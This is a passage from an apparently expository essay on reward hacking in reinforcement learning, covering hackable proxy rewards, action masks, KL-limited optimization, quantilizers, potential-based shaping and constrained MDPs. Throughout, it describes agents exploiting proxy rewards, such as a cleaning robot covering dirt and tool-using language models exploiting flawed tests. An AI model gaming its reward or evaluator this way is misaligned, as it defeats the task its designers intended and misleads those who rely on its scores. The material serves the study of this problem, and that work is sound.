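|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone outscores the bedroom and kitchen together |
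| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the attic and bedroom outscore the kitchen alone |

In the last row, the attic and bedroom together earn 2 on the proxy and the kitchen earns 1, but the owner values the attic and bedroom at 2.5 and the kitchen at 3. Raising the kitchen's value from 2 to 3 makes a safe proxy unsafe. A designer who knows only roughly what the owner wants can't tell whether the proxy is safe.

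The safe rows also depend on the robot either always cleaning a given room or never cleaning it. Suppose the robot in the first row can act at random. If it cleans only the attic, on six days out of ten, it averages 0.6 on both rewards. If it cleans the attic on five days out of ten and the kitchen every day, it averages 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 for the owner. The proxy ranks the first policy higher but the owner prefers the second, so the pair has become hackable.

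Theorem 1 of the paper generalizes this to any set of policies that contains a policy along with every policy obtained by a sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. Two non-trivial rewards can be unhackable over such a set only if they are equivalent.

The proof again treats policies as points, this time with their visits to each state and action as coordinates. Return is a weighted sum of these visits, so the points with equal return under one reward form a flat surface, like a contour line on an evenly sloping hillside. If two rewards have different surfaces through the same point, moving in some direction raises return under one and lowers it under the other. Because the set has volume, it contains a policy a short way in that direction, which makes the pair hackable. The rewards in an unhackable pair must therefore have the same surfaces, and since return changes evenly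 from one surface to the next, they must rank all the policies in the set identically.

A designer might narrow the set to policies that score within a small margin of the best possible, or to policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state. Skalse and colleagues show that both of these smaller sets still have volume, so the theorem applies to them too.

Theorem 2 gives a more encouraging result for finite sets of policies, such as all the deterministic policies in a problem with finitely many states and actions. If at least two policies in the set behave differently, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. One way to find such a proxy is to change the true reward gradually into its negative, avoiding trivial rewards on the way. Some pair of policies must swap places in the ranking, and they tie just before they swap. The reward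 at the first tie gives equal rank to some policies that the true reward ranks differently, but it never puts a worse policy above a better one.

The theorem shows that such a proxy exists, but finding it this way requires knowing the true reward. The proxy isn't always simpler than the true reward either, because it may separate policies that the true reward ranks equally. There may also be few distinctions it can ignore. In a world with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies, Skalse and colleagues found that any reward giving three of them the same return also gives that return to the fourth.

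### What the theorems imply for masks

Skalse and colleagues don't discuss action masks, so the following is an inference from their Theorem 1. Every masked policy gives the deleted action a probability of 0, so the set of masked policies has no volume within the original policy set, and the theorem seems at first not to apply to it.

However, a designer could get the same restriction by changing what an action does instead of removing it. Suppose that wherever the mask applies, "cover" becomes a second button for "move up", with the same effect and the same rewards. The robot can do exactly what the masked robot can do, but it has its original six buttons, and its policies have volume again. Theorem 1 then applies once we leave out any states the robot can no longer reach. The proxy and the true reward are therefore hackable over the remaining behaviour, unless they rank it identically or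 one of them is trivial.

Masking actions therefore leaves a smaller problem of the same kind. A reversal is still possible unless the two rewards agree on the remaining behaviours, and removing the worst known behaviour doesn't by itself make them agree.

One example is the robot whose charging dock is in the attic, which can't clean anything else until the attic is clean. This restriction made a proxy that rewards only attic cleaning unhackable, as long as the robot never acts at random. If the robot instead chooses at random each day, staying on its dock on four days out of ten and cleaning all three rooms on the other six, it averages 0.6 on the proxy and 1.8 for the owner. If it cleans only the attic every day, it averages 1 on both, which is better on the proxy but worse for the owner.

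In practice, a reversal matters only if the learner encounters it. Skalse and colleagues say that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it matters little that a dishwashing reward gives no credit for doing so. They suggest that later work should weight each reversal by how likely training is to reach it.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimizing a proxy reward eventually lowers the true one. They generated many small decision problems, including grids, cliff walks, trees and random networks of states. For each problem they drew a random true reward and ten proxies at various distances from it, then optimized each proxy progressively harder. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward peaked and then fell. So training on a hackable pair often causes no such fall. Nobody designed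 these rewards, so the figure isn't an estimate for real projects. It also leaves out cases where the true reward never falls but stays far below what the agent could have achieved.

### Smaller sets and closer sets

Shrinking the set of permitted policies has one guaranteed benefit, which is that it can't increase the largest gap between proxy return and true return, because the larger set already includes every policy in the smaller one. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, defines a policy's gap as its proxy return minus its true return, with both on the same scale. He studies language-model systems that developers improve against an imperfect evaluator by training the model, picking the best of several outputs or rewriting the prompt.

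A ban can't create a worse policy than those already available, but it can make the agent choose the worst of them. The household robot's plans X, Y and Z have gaps of 2, 8 and 0. Banning X leaves the largest gap at 8, consistent with Wahi's result, but the robot switches from X to Y, so its own gap rises from 2 to 8.

The result also leaves open what a real search will find. Wahi notes that a search over a large set may miss a policy that a more structured method finds quickly. By the same reasoning, deleting harmless actions could lead a learner to a loophole sooner, because the learner would have fewer other actions to try.

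Designers also restrict agents by keeping them close to a starting policy, as with the walking robot that can only make small corrections to a hand-written controller. Wahi shows that this can be unsafe even when the starting policy is safe, using an example with three possible outputs. The starting policy produces each output a third of the time. All three are worthless under the true reward, and the proxy gives 1 to the second output and 0 to the others. Wahi compares two sets of policies, each containing the starting policy and one alternative.

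| Set | Probabilities in the alternative policy | Distance from the start | Largest gap in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.280 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.33, 0.40, 0.27 | 0.013 | 0.40 |

Distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is 0 when they are identical. Set A allows a much larger move than set B but has the smaller gap, because its alternative moves away from the output that the proxy overrates, while set B's moves towards it. As Wahi points out, the true reward is 0 throughout, so the example shows how far the proxy can overstate performance but involves no loss of performance.

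A larger calculation does show a loss. Wahi takes five outputs and a starting policy with an average true reward of 0.31, then compares several ways of optimizing the policy. One restricted method can shift probability only along a single fixed pattern and by a limited amount. When the proxy overrates two initially rare outputs, this method ends with a true reward of 0.60. A method that picks the highest-scoring of many samples rises to 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 as the number of samples grows. The restricted method also shifts towards the two overrated outputs, but its limits stop it from concentrating entirely on the worse one.

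Wahi then moves the proxy's largest error to an output that the starting policy already produces half the time. With the same limits, the restricted method now ends with a true reward of 0.04 and a proxy reward of 0.87. Limiting how far a policy can move may contain the damage from loopholes far from the starting policy, but it gives little protection against nearby ones.

### Bounding what is left

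Defenders of restriction can accept all of these examples. Moving an exploit does harm only if a harmful loophole remains, and a designer can sometimes show that none does or that the remaining ones are small. In Osei's original gridworld, the designer can prove that the loophole left after deleting the "cover" action can cause a loss of at most one unit, so the robot is still useful even though it is hackable in the strict sense.

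A limit on distance can also give a bound. Suppose that the proxy's error on any output lies in a range of width M, and that a policy is at distance d from the start. Wahi derives from a standard inequality that the policy's gap differs from the starting policy's gap by at most

M × √(d/2).

For the alternative in set B, M is 1 and d is 0.013, so the gap can grow by at most about 0.08. It grows by 0.07, from 0.33 to 0.40. The bound does not limit the initial gap of 0.33, so it is most useful when the designer already has reason to trust the starting policy.

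Some measurements also support restriction. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), hardening the environment cut the exploit rate of tool-using language models from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the models completed about 83% of tasks either way. The rate would not have fallen if the models had replaced every blocked exploit with another that the tests could detect.

When nobody can list the loopholes or bound the harm they could do, a designer can instead limit how hard the agent optimizes, without changing the reward or the permitted actions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced one such proposal, Jessica Taylor's quantilizer. The motivating example is an agent that is told to win money on the stock market and would do so without regard for whether it caused a crash. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the top-scoring 10% of a base distribution, such as what people normally do in the same situation,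 rather than taking the highest-scoring action.

This limits how much the agent can favour any loophole. With a 10% cut-off, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If people would cause a disaster one time in 10,000, the quantilizer causes it at most one time in 1,000, even if the disaster has the highest score and an ordinary optimizer would choose it every time. The designer only needs to know that dangerous actions are rare in the base distribution, not which actions they are. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten one.

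A quantilizer also gives up most of the benefit of an unusually good action. Its risk adds up too, so an agent that makes 100 separate choices, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster, has nearly a 10% chance of at least one disaster. *Embedded Agency* also asks how a designer should estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk, and a quantilizer's cut-off depends on both.

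## The case for shaping that leaves the best behaviour unchanged

Masks, shields and quantilizers all rule out or discourage some behaviour, which may include the best available. A designer who wants to avoid this risk can leave every action available and add guidance that speeds up learning without changing which behaviour is best.

In the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto (2018, chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*) write that the reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". Their example is a chess program, which should earn reward only for winning. If it also earned reward for taking pieces, it might find a way to take them even if that meant losing the game. Suppose a win earns 1 point, a loss earns −1, and the designer adds 9 points for taking the queen. A program that takes the queen and loses earns 8 points, while one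 that wins without taking it earns 1.

Sutton and Barto would put knowledge of how to win in the initial policy or the initial value function, which holds the agent's first estimates of the expected return from each state. A mistake there is usually temporary. If the program starts with too high an estimate for positions where it is a queen ahead, losing from them lowers the estimate. The 9-point bonus arrives in every game, so more play doesn't correct it.

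### Paying for the change in a score

Ng and colleagues devised a bonus that cancels itself out. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), the potential, which says how promising the state looks. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent earns points for reaching a more promising state and gives them back when it leaves. Over a whole run that starts in s₀, the discounted payments are

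[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and every later term cancels in the same way. If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The total depends on where the agent started and not on anything it did, so for every policy π,

J′(π) = J(π) − Φ(s₀),

where J′ is the return with shaping. If the starting state varies, the average potential of the starting states takes the place of Φ(s₀). Every policy loses the same amount, so the ranking of policies and the gaps between them stay the same. As Klassen points out, this protects near-optimal policies too: a policy within one point of the best under the shaped reward is also within one point of the best under the original.

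In Klassen's corridor, each move loses 1 point except the last, which earns 100. The plain 3-point bonus let an agent gain points by shuttling endlessly. Klassen instead gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 9. Without a discount, a forward move between positions still earns 2 points, but a backward move now loses 4, so shuttling loses points overall.

| Route from the first position | Original reward | Plain bonus | Potentials |
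|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One step back on the way | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten steps back on the way | 77 | 116 | 86 |

With the plain bonus, the slowest of the three routes scores highest. With potential-based shaping, every route scores 9 points more than under the original reward, so going straight to the goal is still best.

The same method repairs the chess bonus. Let the potential be the program's lead in material, with a queen counting as 9, and let it be zero once the game is over. Taking the queen still gives 9 points immediately, but the final move cancels whatever lead or deficit remains. A program that takes the queen and loses gets 9 − 9 − 1 = −1, while one that sacrifices its own queen and wins gets −9 + 9 + 1 = 1.

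Ng and colleagues also show that this form is necessary unless the designer knows more about the task. Any other change, apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, may make a worse policy the best one. Other bonuses can be safe in a known task. In the corridor, a bonus of 1 point per forward move is harmless because a step forward and back still loses 1 point overall. Shuttling gains points only when the bonus exceeds 2. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. To rely on such a change, a designer must know how the task works, which is often what the agent has to learn.

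### Shaping within a restricted set

Because the shift is the same for every policy, potential-based shaping also preserves the order of policies within a smaller set. If a mask leaves a robot with 50 policies out of 1,000, those 50 keep their original order. The designer of the hot-water tank could use a shield to prevent overflows and potentials to guide the agent towards saving energy, then revise the potentials without rechecking the shield.

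A plain bonus can lead the agent to a worse policy when the designer also restricts its choices. Suppose three policies have true rewards of 10, 5 and 4, and a bonus raises the third to 6. The first still has the highest reward, so the bonus doesn't change the agent's choice. If the designer later removes the first policy, the agent chooses the third, although the second has a higher true reward.

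### The same effect as a better starting guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that potential-based shaping has the same effect as the initial value function Sutton and Barto recommend.

Wiewiora's proof concerns Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table with one Q-value for each action in each state. After each step, the agent adds the reward it received to γ times the highest Q-value in the next state, then moves the Q-value of the chosen action part of the way towards that sum. Wiewiora compares two learners. One starts from some table and receives shaping rewards. The other starts from the same table with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s, and receives no shaping rewards.

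Suppose the agent is in the second position in the corridor, where the potential is 3, and each update moves a Q-value halfway to its target. The shaped learner starts with all its Q-values at 0. A step forward gives it −1 + 3 = 2 points, so its Q-value for "forward" becomes 1. A step back gives it −1 − 3 = −4 points, so its Q-value for "back" becomes −2. The other learner starts with Q-values of 3 for both actions in this position, 6 in the next position and 0 in the previous one. Its target for "forward" is −1 + 6 = 5, so that Q-value rises from 3 to 4. Its target for "back" is −1 + 0 = −1, so that Q-value falls from 3 to 1.

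Both learners now rate "forward" 3 points above "back". Wiewiora proves by induction that if they have the same experiences, their Q-values always differ by exactly Φ(s). This difference is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect any rule that chooses actions by comparing their Q-values. These rules include always taking the best action, usually taking the best action but sometimes a random one, and choosing better actions more often the larger their lead.

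For a learner that stores its values in a table, Wiewiora therefore advises using the potentials as the initial values. He thinks shaping may still help when the states are continuous and cannot be listed in a table. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, add that setting the initial values can be difficult when a neural network estimates them.

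*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) says the two methods match only under "unrealistically strict conditions", namely that both learners see the same sequence of samples. This is less strict than it sounds for learners that use tables, because at every step the two learners have the same probability of choosing any given action, so any given history is equally likely for both. Neural networks are a bigger departure, because updating one state's estimate also changes the estimates for others. Müller and Kudenko note that the equivalence also fails when the potentials change during training, although the best policy stays the same.

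### Episodes that stop early

The cancellation in the sum needs the run to continue indefinitely or to end in a state with a fixed potential. In practice, training usually cuts an episode off after some number of steps, H. Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, analyse the term this leaves behind:

shaped return = original return + γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀).

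The last state, s_H, depends on the agent's behaviour, so the shift is no longer the same for every policy.

Suppose the robot in the corridor has a battery that lasts three moves, and a prize of 5 points lies one step behind its starting position. Taking the prize ends the episode. The robot can't reach the goal, so the best it can do is take the prize. With Klassen's potentials, three moves forward earn 2 points each, or 6 in total, so the shaped reward favours running out of battery one step short of the goal, even though the original reward for doing that is −3.

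Canonaco and colleagues, following earlier work by Grześ, fix this by counting the potential as zero in whatever state the episode stops. The reward for the third move forward is then −1 − 6 = −7, which gives the correct total of −3. But if the three-move limit exists only to save computing time, and the robot will later run without it, the leftover term favours the right choice. Going forward is then worth 97 points, and the potential of the last position stands in for the reward beyond the cut-off.

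Canonaco and colleagues also work out when the leftover term is harmless. In a task with a single goal, it doesn't change the ranking of policies that reach the goal within the step limit. In other tasks, the best policy stays the best if the limit is long enough. With γ = 0.99, rewards of up to 1 a step, potentials of up to 100 and a best policy one point ahead of the next, their formula gives a limit of about 530 steps. Preserving the whole ranking requires a longer limit, because the limit then depends on the smallest gap between any two policies.

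### Potentials that slow learning down

The guarantee covers which policy is best but not how quickly the agent finds it. Ng and colleagues report that potentials based on distance or subgoals can substantially shorten learning. In one of their grids, the agent moves in its chosen direction 80% of the time and loses 1 point per step. They estimate a state's value as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, and use either the full estimate or half of it as the potential.

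An ideal potential would be the best policy's return from each state. Every optimal action would then have a shaped reward of zero and every other action a negative one, so the agent would only need to look one step ahead. Even this can fail in practice. Müller and Kudenko gave a learner these ideal potentials in a 25-by-25 grid and varied only the starting Q-value. When every Q-value started at −1 or at 1, the learner hadn't converged after 100,000 steps. Starting at 0, it converged quickly but took much longer to settle, because in rarely visited states an untried action looked as good as the best one it knew. The fourth setting, which solved the problem, is printed as 0.01 but described as pessimistic about the optimal actions, so it was presumably −0.01.

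They propose adding a constant to the potential of every state that doesn't end the episode, which shifts the reward for ordinary steps to suit the starting Q-values. Suppose each step has a reward of −1, γ is 0.99, and the Q-values start at 0. Subtracting 100 from these potentials adds 1 to the reward for each ordinary step, cancelling the −1. But the potential of a final state must stay at 0, so any move that ends the episode receives an extra reward of 100, whether it reaches the goal or falls into a pit. The best policy hasn't changed, but early in training the agent may concentrate on ending the episode any way it can.

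Discounting causes a similar problem. With γ = 0.99, moving from a potential of 100 to one of 100.5 gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 100.5 − 100, or about −0.5, which penalises the agent for a small improvement. If the potentials are negative, the agent can gain reward for a small step in the wrong direction. Müller and Kudenko show that no continuous potential avoids both errors.

Designers may also find it hard to write a good potential. Canonaco and colleagues instead ask the designer for a simplified version of the task, solve it, and use the solution as the potential. For a maze of eight rooms, the simplified task contains only the rooms and the connections between them. With this potential, Q-learning outperformed an earlier method that avoids the cut-off problem by training two agents. They also report that on three Atari games a simple network with shaping matched more specialised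 image-processing networks. For these games they allowed departures from the theory that made the method feasible or improved results, so the guarantee may not apply.

An instructor may give advice by saying "good" or "bad" after each action instead of scoring states. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed learning a potential from such advice during training, and claimed that the best policy would stay the same. Behboudian (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, showed that it could change. Her corrected version restored the guarantee, but good advice then no longer sped up learning. Her alternative leaves the reward unchanged and biases the agent's choice of actions towards the advice, gradually removing the bias. In tests that included a gridworld and a pole-balancing task, the agent learned faster with good advice and still found the best policy with misleading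 advice. This method is close to Sutton and Barto's suggestion of putting knowledge in the initial policy.

### The best policy for the wrong reward

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy of whatever reward the designer starts with, including a bad one. Osei's cleaning robot had this kind of shaping and still covered dirt instead of delivering it, because covering dirt already scored best on the sensor before she added the shaping terms. In general, if a proxy and a true reward are a hackable pair, they remain one after the designer adds potentials to the proxy. The method avoids loopholes that a careless bonus would create, like the circling bicycle's, but it leaves any loophole already in the reward. If it speeds up learning, it may also help the agent find that loophole sooner.

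A designer also cannot use potentials to discourage a known loophole permanently. Suppose Osei had set the potential at −2 for each rug on the floor. The robot would lose about 2 points when it laid a rug. It would then gain 0.1 points for every step the rug stayed down, and 2 points when the episode ended and the potential returned to zero. With the discount, these gains exactly cancel the loss. A penalty that changes the robot's best policy has to depart from the potential-based form, as Osei's fine did.

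Müller and Kudenko also point out that if the original reward is no higher for ending at the goal than for ending elsewhere, no potential can add that incentive.

### When the designer's own reward isn't the best one to give

Preserving the best policy is useful only if the agent can find that policy or get close to it. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separate the designer's measure of success from the reward the agent learns from. Their optimal rewards problem is to find the reward that makes a particular agent, in particular environments, score highest on the designer's measure. The designer's measure is itself one of the candidate rewards, so the best reward does at least as well as that measure, and sometimes better.

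In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lives in a small grid with food in one place and water in another. Success is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Of the many rewards they tried on agents with a limited lifetime, the best one took thirst into account, although thirst isn't part of the measure of success.

Reddy, Celani and colleagues (2016) had a similar experience in *Learning to Soar in Turbulent Environments*, which trained a simulated glider to gain height in rising air. Giving a reward at the end of each 2.5-minute flight for the height gained, with a large penalty for touching the ground, didn't work. The reward that worked best combined the vertical speed of the air and its acceleration at each second. The acceleration term resembles potential-based shaping, since it rewards the change in wind speed. The speed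 term doesn't, and it ignores the height the glider loses by sinking through the air. Sutton and Barto also depart from their own rule in their textbook, where the agent Dyna-Q+ gets a bonus for actions it hasn't tried for a long time.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, attribute the benefit of a different reward to the agent's limits, such as planning only a few steps ahead or relying on an inaccurate model of the world. An agent that could always find the best policy in its permitted set would already do as well as possible with the designer's own reward, so a different reward can help only by compensating for mistakes in the search.

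Suppose a delivery robot can cross a bridge or take a longer road to the same place. A delivery earns 10 points by the bridge and 6 by the road. The robot falls off the bridge one time in five and loses 50 points when it does, so the bridge is worth 10 − 10 = 0 points on average. But the robot's model of the world doesn't include falling. If it plans with the true reward, it expects 10 points from the bridge, takes it, and gets 0 on average. If the designer subtracts 5 points for using the bridge, the robot expects 5 from the bridge and 6 from the road, so it takes the road and gets 6.

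Potentials can't achieve this, because both routes start and end in the same places, so their values shift by the same amount. They can help a robot whose only limit is that it plans a few steps ahead, since they act as an estimate of what lies beyond its last step. *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2011) shows that for many planning agents, changing the reward can do everything such an estimate can do, and that it does better when the agent also makes other approximations.

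The disadvantage is that the best reward depends on the agent's weaknesses. If the robot later learns to cross the bridge without falling, each delivery over the bridge would earn the full 10 points, but the fine still makes the robot choose the road, which earns 4 points less. Closing the bridge to the robot would have had the same effect, before and after it learned to cross safely.

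## The case that a penalty and a prohibition are the same tool

The delivery robot that planned without knowing it could fall off the bridge expected the bridge to earn it 4 points more than the road. It therefore took the road whether the designer closed the bridge or subtracted 5 points for crossing it, and any penalty above 4 points would have had the same effect. On this view, a mask is a penalty so large that the agent never chooses the masked action, and a limit on how often an agent may do something is equivalent to a particular penalty each time it does it.

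The mathematics supports much of this view. A penalty and a prohibition differ mainly when the designer wants some of a behaviour rather than none, or doesn't know how much the agent could gain from it.

### How large a fine amounts to a ban

Suppose each step gives a reward between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.95, so no policy can earn a return above 20 from any state. If the agent always has a permitted alternative, a penalty of more than 20 on a forbidden action outweighs anything the action could bring, so the best policy never takes it. Raising the penalty to 1,000 doesn't change the best policy or its return, because that policy never incurs it.

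The fine has to be larger when it arrives long after the decision. Suppose the designer fines a crash, but the turn that makes the crash unavoidable comes 50 steps earlier. When the agent chooses the turn, discounting shrinks the fine to about 8% of its size, so only a fine above about 260 points is certain to be large enough.

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Value Functions* that some finite penalty always makes the best policy for a task satisfy the safety constraint as well, and that larger penalties do no harm to that policy. They add that a designer often can't compute the smallest sufficient penalty. The result concerns the best policy, and a learner may still struggle to reach it when penalties are very large.

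### A budget and its price

Many limits are not outright bans. A delivery robot might have to make as many deliveries as it can while crossing a footpath at most ten times a day on average. The standard model for such tasks is the constrained Markov decision process, which Altman set out in a 1999 book. It has states, actions and rewards like any other reinforcement learning problem, plus a cost for each action in each state and a budget d. The agent looks for the policy with the highest return among those whose expected total cost stays within the budget:

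maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

The designer could instead charge the agent a price λ for each unit of cost. The function that combines the two is the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d).

When λ is fixed, the term λd is the same for every policy, so maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with λ times the cost subtracted from each reward. Osei's penalty for covering dirt has this form, with λ = 2.

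A policy within the budget has C(π) − d ≤ 0, so its L is at least as high as its return. For any penalty weight, the highest L is therefore an upper limit on the best return within the budget. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest of these limits and that best return. If the gap is zero, the highest L at some penalty weight equals the best return. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* shows that the gap is zero under suitable conditions.

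*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves the result in its title for problems with continuous states and actions. The proof assumes that rewards and costs are bounded, that at least one policy keeps its cost strictly below the budget (Slater's condition), and that the agent can use any policy, including randomized ones.

The proof relies on mixing policies. Suppose one policy earns 10 points at a cost of 4 and another earns 6 at a cost of 1. Some randomised policy visits each state and takes each action there with a frequency halfway between theirs, so it earns 8 points at a cost of 2.5. The curve of best return against budget therefore never falls below a line segment joining two of its points. At any budget above the minimum, we can then draw a straight line that touches the curve without crossing it. The slope of this line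 is the matching price, which is roughly how much return one more unit of budget would add.

Paternain and colleagues conclude that penalty weights and constraint limits describe the same set of trade-offs, although the relation between a limit and its corresponding weight isn't simple, and the limit is often much easier to specify. They also show that a flexible enough neural network can make the loss from not using the full set of policies as small as the designer likes.

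The theorem doesn't cover an outright ban, because a ban sets the budget to zero and no policy can go below that. The calculation with the 20-point fine does cover it. The gap can also reopen if the designer wants the budget to hold however the environment behaves. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the gap is above zero when a transition probability may lie anywhere in a range, and closes when the range narrows to a single value.

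### A budget that no single price enforces

Suppose an agent faces the same choice at every step. Action a earns 1 point and has a cost of 1, while action b earns nothing and has no cost. The average cost may not exceed 0.3. The best policy chooses action a 30% of the time and earns an average of 0.3 points per step.

| Price per unit of cost | Net reward for a | Net reward for b | Best policy | Average cost |
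|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | always a | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | every policy ties | anything from 0 to 1 |
| 1.1 | −0.1 | 0 | always b | 0 |

With a penalty below 1, the agent uses more than three times its budget, and with a penalty above 1, it earns nothing. At exactly 1, the Lagrangian is 0.3 for every policy, so the agent has no reason to prefer the 30% policy to any other. The theorem still holds, because 0.3 is the best return the budget allows, but the penalty doesn't determine which policy achieves it.

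*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), by the same four researchers who proved the 2019 theorem, makes this point with an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third region. Flipping a coin at every step solves the problem. If the designer instead gives a reward of less than 1 point for each visit to the first two regions, the agent spends as much time as it can in the third. If either reward goes above 1, the agent settles permanently in the region with the higher reward. The paper proves that the best policies for the constrained problem are always among the best policies when the rewards are set to the matching values, but other policies may tie with them.

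In the essay *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári (2020) calls the belief that the right penalty can replace a constraint "the scalarization fallacy". An ordinary decision problem always has a best policy that never acts at random, but the best policies for a constrained problem may all be random. He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who chooses evenly at random, every strategy does equally well, but only playing evenly at random is safe if the opponent adapts.

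Szepesvári's broader argument is about the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's claim that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis is limiting for problems with constraints of this kind. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) similarly show in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* that no reward that stays fixed over time can express a class of goals that includes constrained decision processes. Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* to specify exactly which requirements a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

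Prices work well on tasks where the budget happens to match the cost of a policy that doesn't randomise. Suppose the agent also has an action m that earns 0.6 at a cost of 0.3. Any price between about 0.57 and 2 makes "always m" the best policy, and that policy meets the budget exactly. If the budget rises to 0.5, the best policy mixes m with a, and the difficulty returns.

*Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves, for a broad class of finite problems, that with K limits on average cost some optimal policy randomises in at most K states. With one limit, the right penalty can therefore settle the agent's choice in all but one state. The example with actions a and b has only one state, so the choice there is left unsettled.

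Penalties do worse in systems that can't mix at all. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example in which a system chooses an angle x between 0 and 90 degrees to minimize cos x while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The best angle is 30 degrees. If the designer replaces the limit with a penalty equal to a fixed coefficient times sin x, the best angle is 90 degrees for any coefficient below 1 and 0 degrees for any coefficient above 1. At exactly 1, the two extremes tie, and 30 degrees is worse than either.

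### Letting the price move

A designer can recover the 30% policy by changing the penalty weight as the agent acts. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues raise the weight when the agent misses its requirement and lower it when the agent does better than required. In the example with a and b, suppose each step changes the weight by half the difference between the cost and 0.3. Playing a raises the weight by 0.35, and playing b lowers it by 0.15. The weight climbs to about 1 and stays near there. Its rises and falls balance only if the agent plays a three times for every seven times it plays b.

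At any moment the agent is still following one of the two extreme policies, so Calvo-Fullana and colleagues warn that a designer can't stop the process and keep the current policy. The penalty weight has to keep changing after training, and the agent needs the current weight as part of its state. They prove that the agent then meets its requirements in the long run and comes close to the best possible return, and that the gap shrinks as the weight is adjusted in smaller steps.

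Szepesvári suggests adjusting the penalty weight quickly and the policy slowly, so that the policy itself converges. In his small simulation it did, though with oscillations. The reverse arrangement, which he found in nearly all the papers that use two speeds, left the policy swinging between extremes. He writes that he hadn't seen a complete analysis of his version.

A mask can meet the same budget by counting how often the agent takes action a and removing the action after three uses in every ten steps. Both versions need a record of the agent's past uses of a, which a fixed penalty doesn't use.

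### When the designer doesn't know the stakes

A fixed fine also differs from a ban when the gain from an action varies. Suppose a warehouse robot can cut through a corridor where people work, at a risk that the designer values at 2 points of harm. The designer either fines the robot 2 points per trip through the corridor or closes it. These are invented figures:

| Situation | Share of trips | Gain on the proxy | True gain minus harm |
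|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary delivery | 90% | 1 | −1 |
| Urgent delivery | 2% | 5 | 3 |
| Faulty clock makes a delivery look urgent | 8% | 5 | −2 |

With the fine, the robot avoids the corridor on ordinary trips and uses it on all the others, because 5 points outweigh the 2-point fine. It gains 3 points on each urgent trip and loses 2 on each faulty one, for an average loss of 0.1 points a trip. Closing the corridor gives exactly 0 and forgoes the urgent deliveries. If the clock failed on only 2% of trips, the fine would beat closing the corridor by 0.02 points a trip. The fine is better as long as false alarms are less than one and a half times as common as real emergencies.

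No other fine would separate the two cases, since both look like a gain of 5. A fine above 5 has the same effect as closing the corridor.

Economists have studied this choice for half a century. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974), a planner wants a firm to produce the right amount of something, such as clean air. The planner can set a price and let the firm maximise its profit, or order a particular amount. If the planner has full knowledge, the two methods are equivalent. The best amount, q*, is the one at which an extra unit brings as much benefit as it costs, B′(q*) = C′(q*). The planner can order q* or set the price at that common value.

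The tools part when the planner is unsure of the firm's costs. If the planner names a price, the firm produces until an extra unit costs that much, so a mistake about costs changes the amount. If the planner orders an amount, the amount is certain but its cost may be too high or too low. Weitzman approximates both curves near the planned amount and derives the expected advantage of the price over the order:

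Δ ≈ σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

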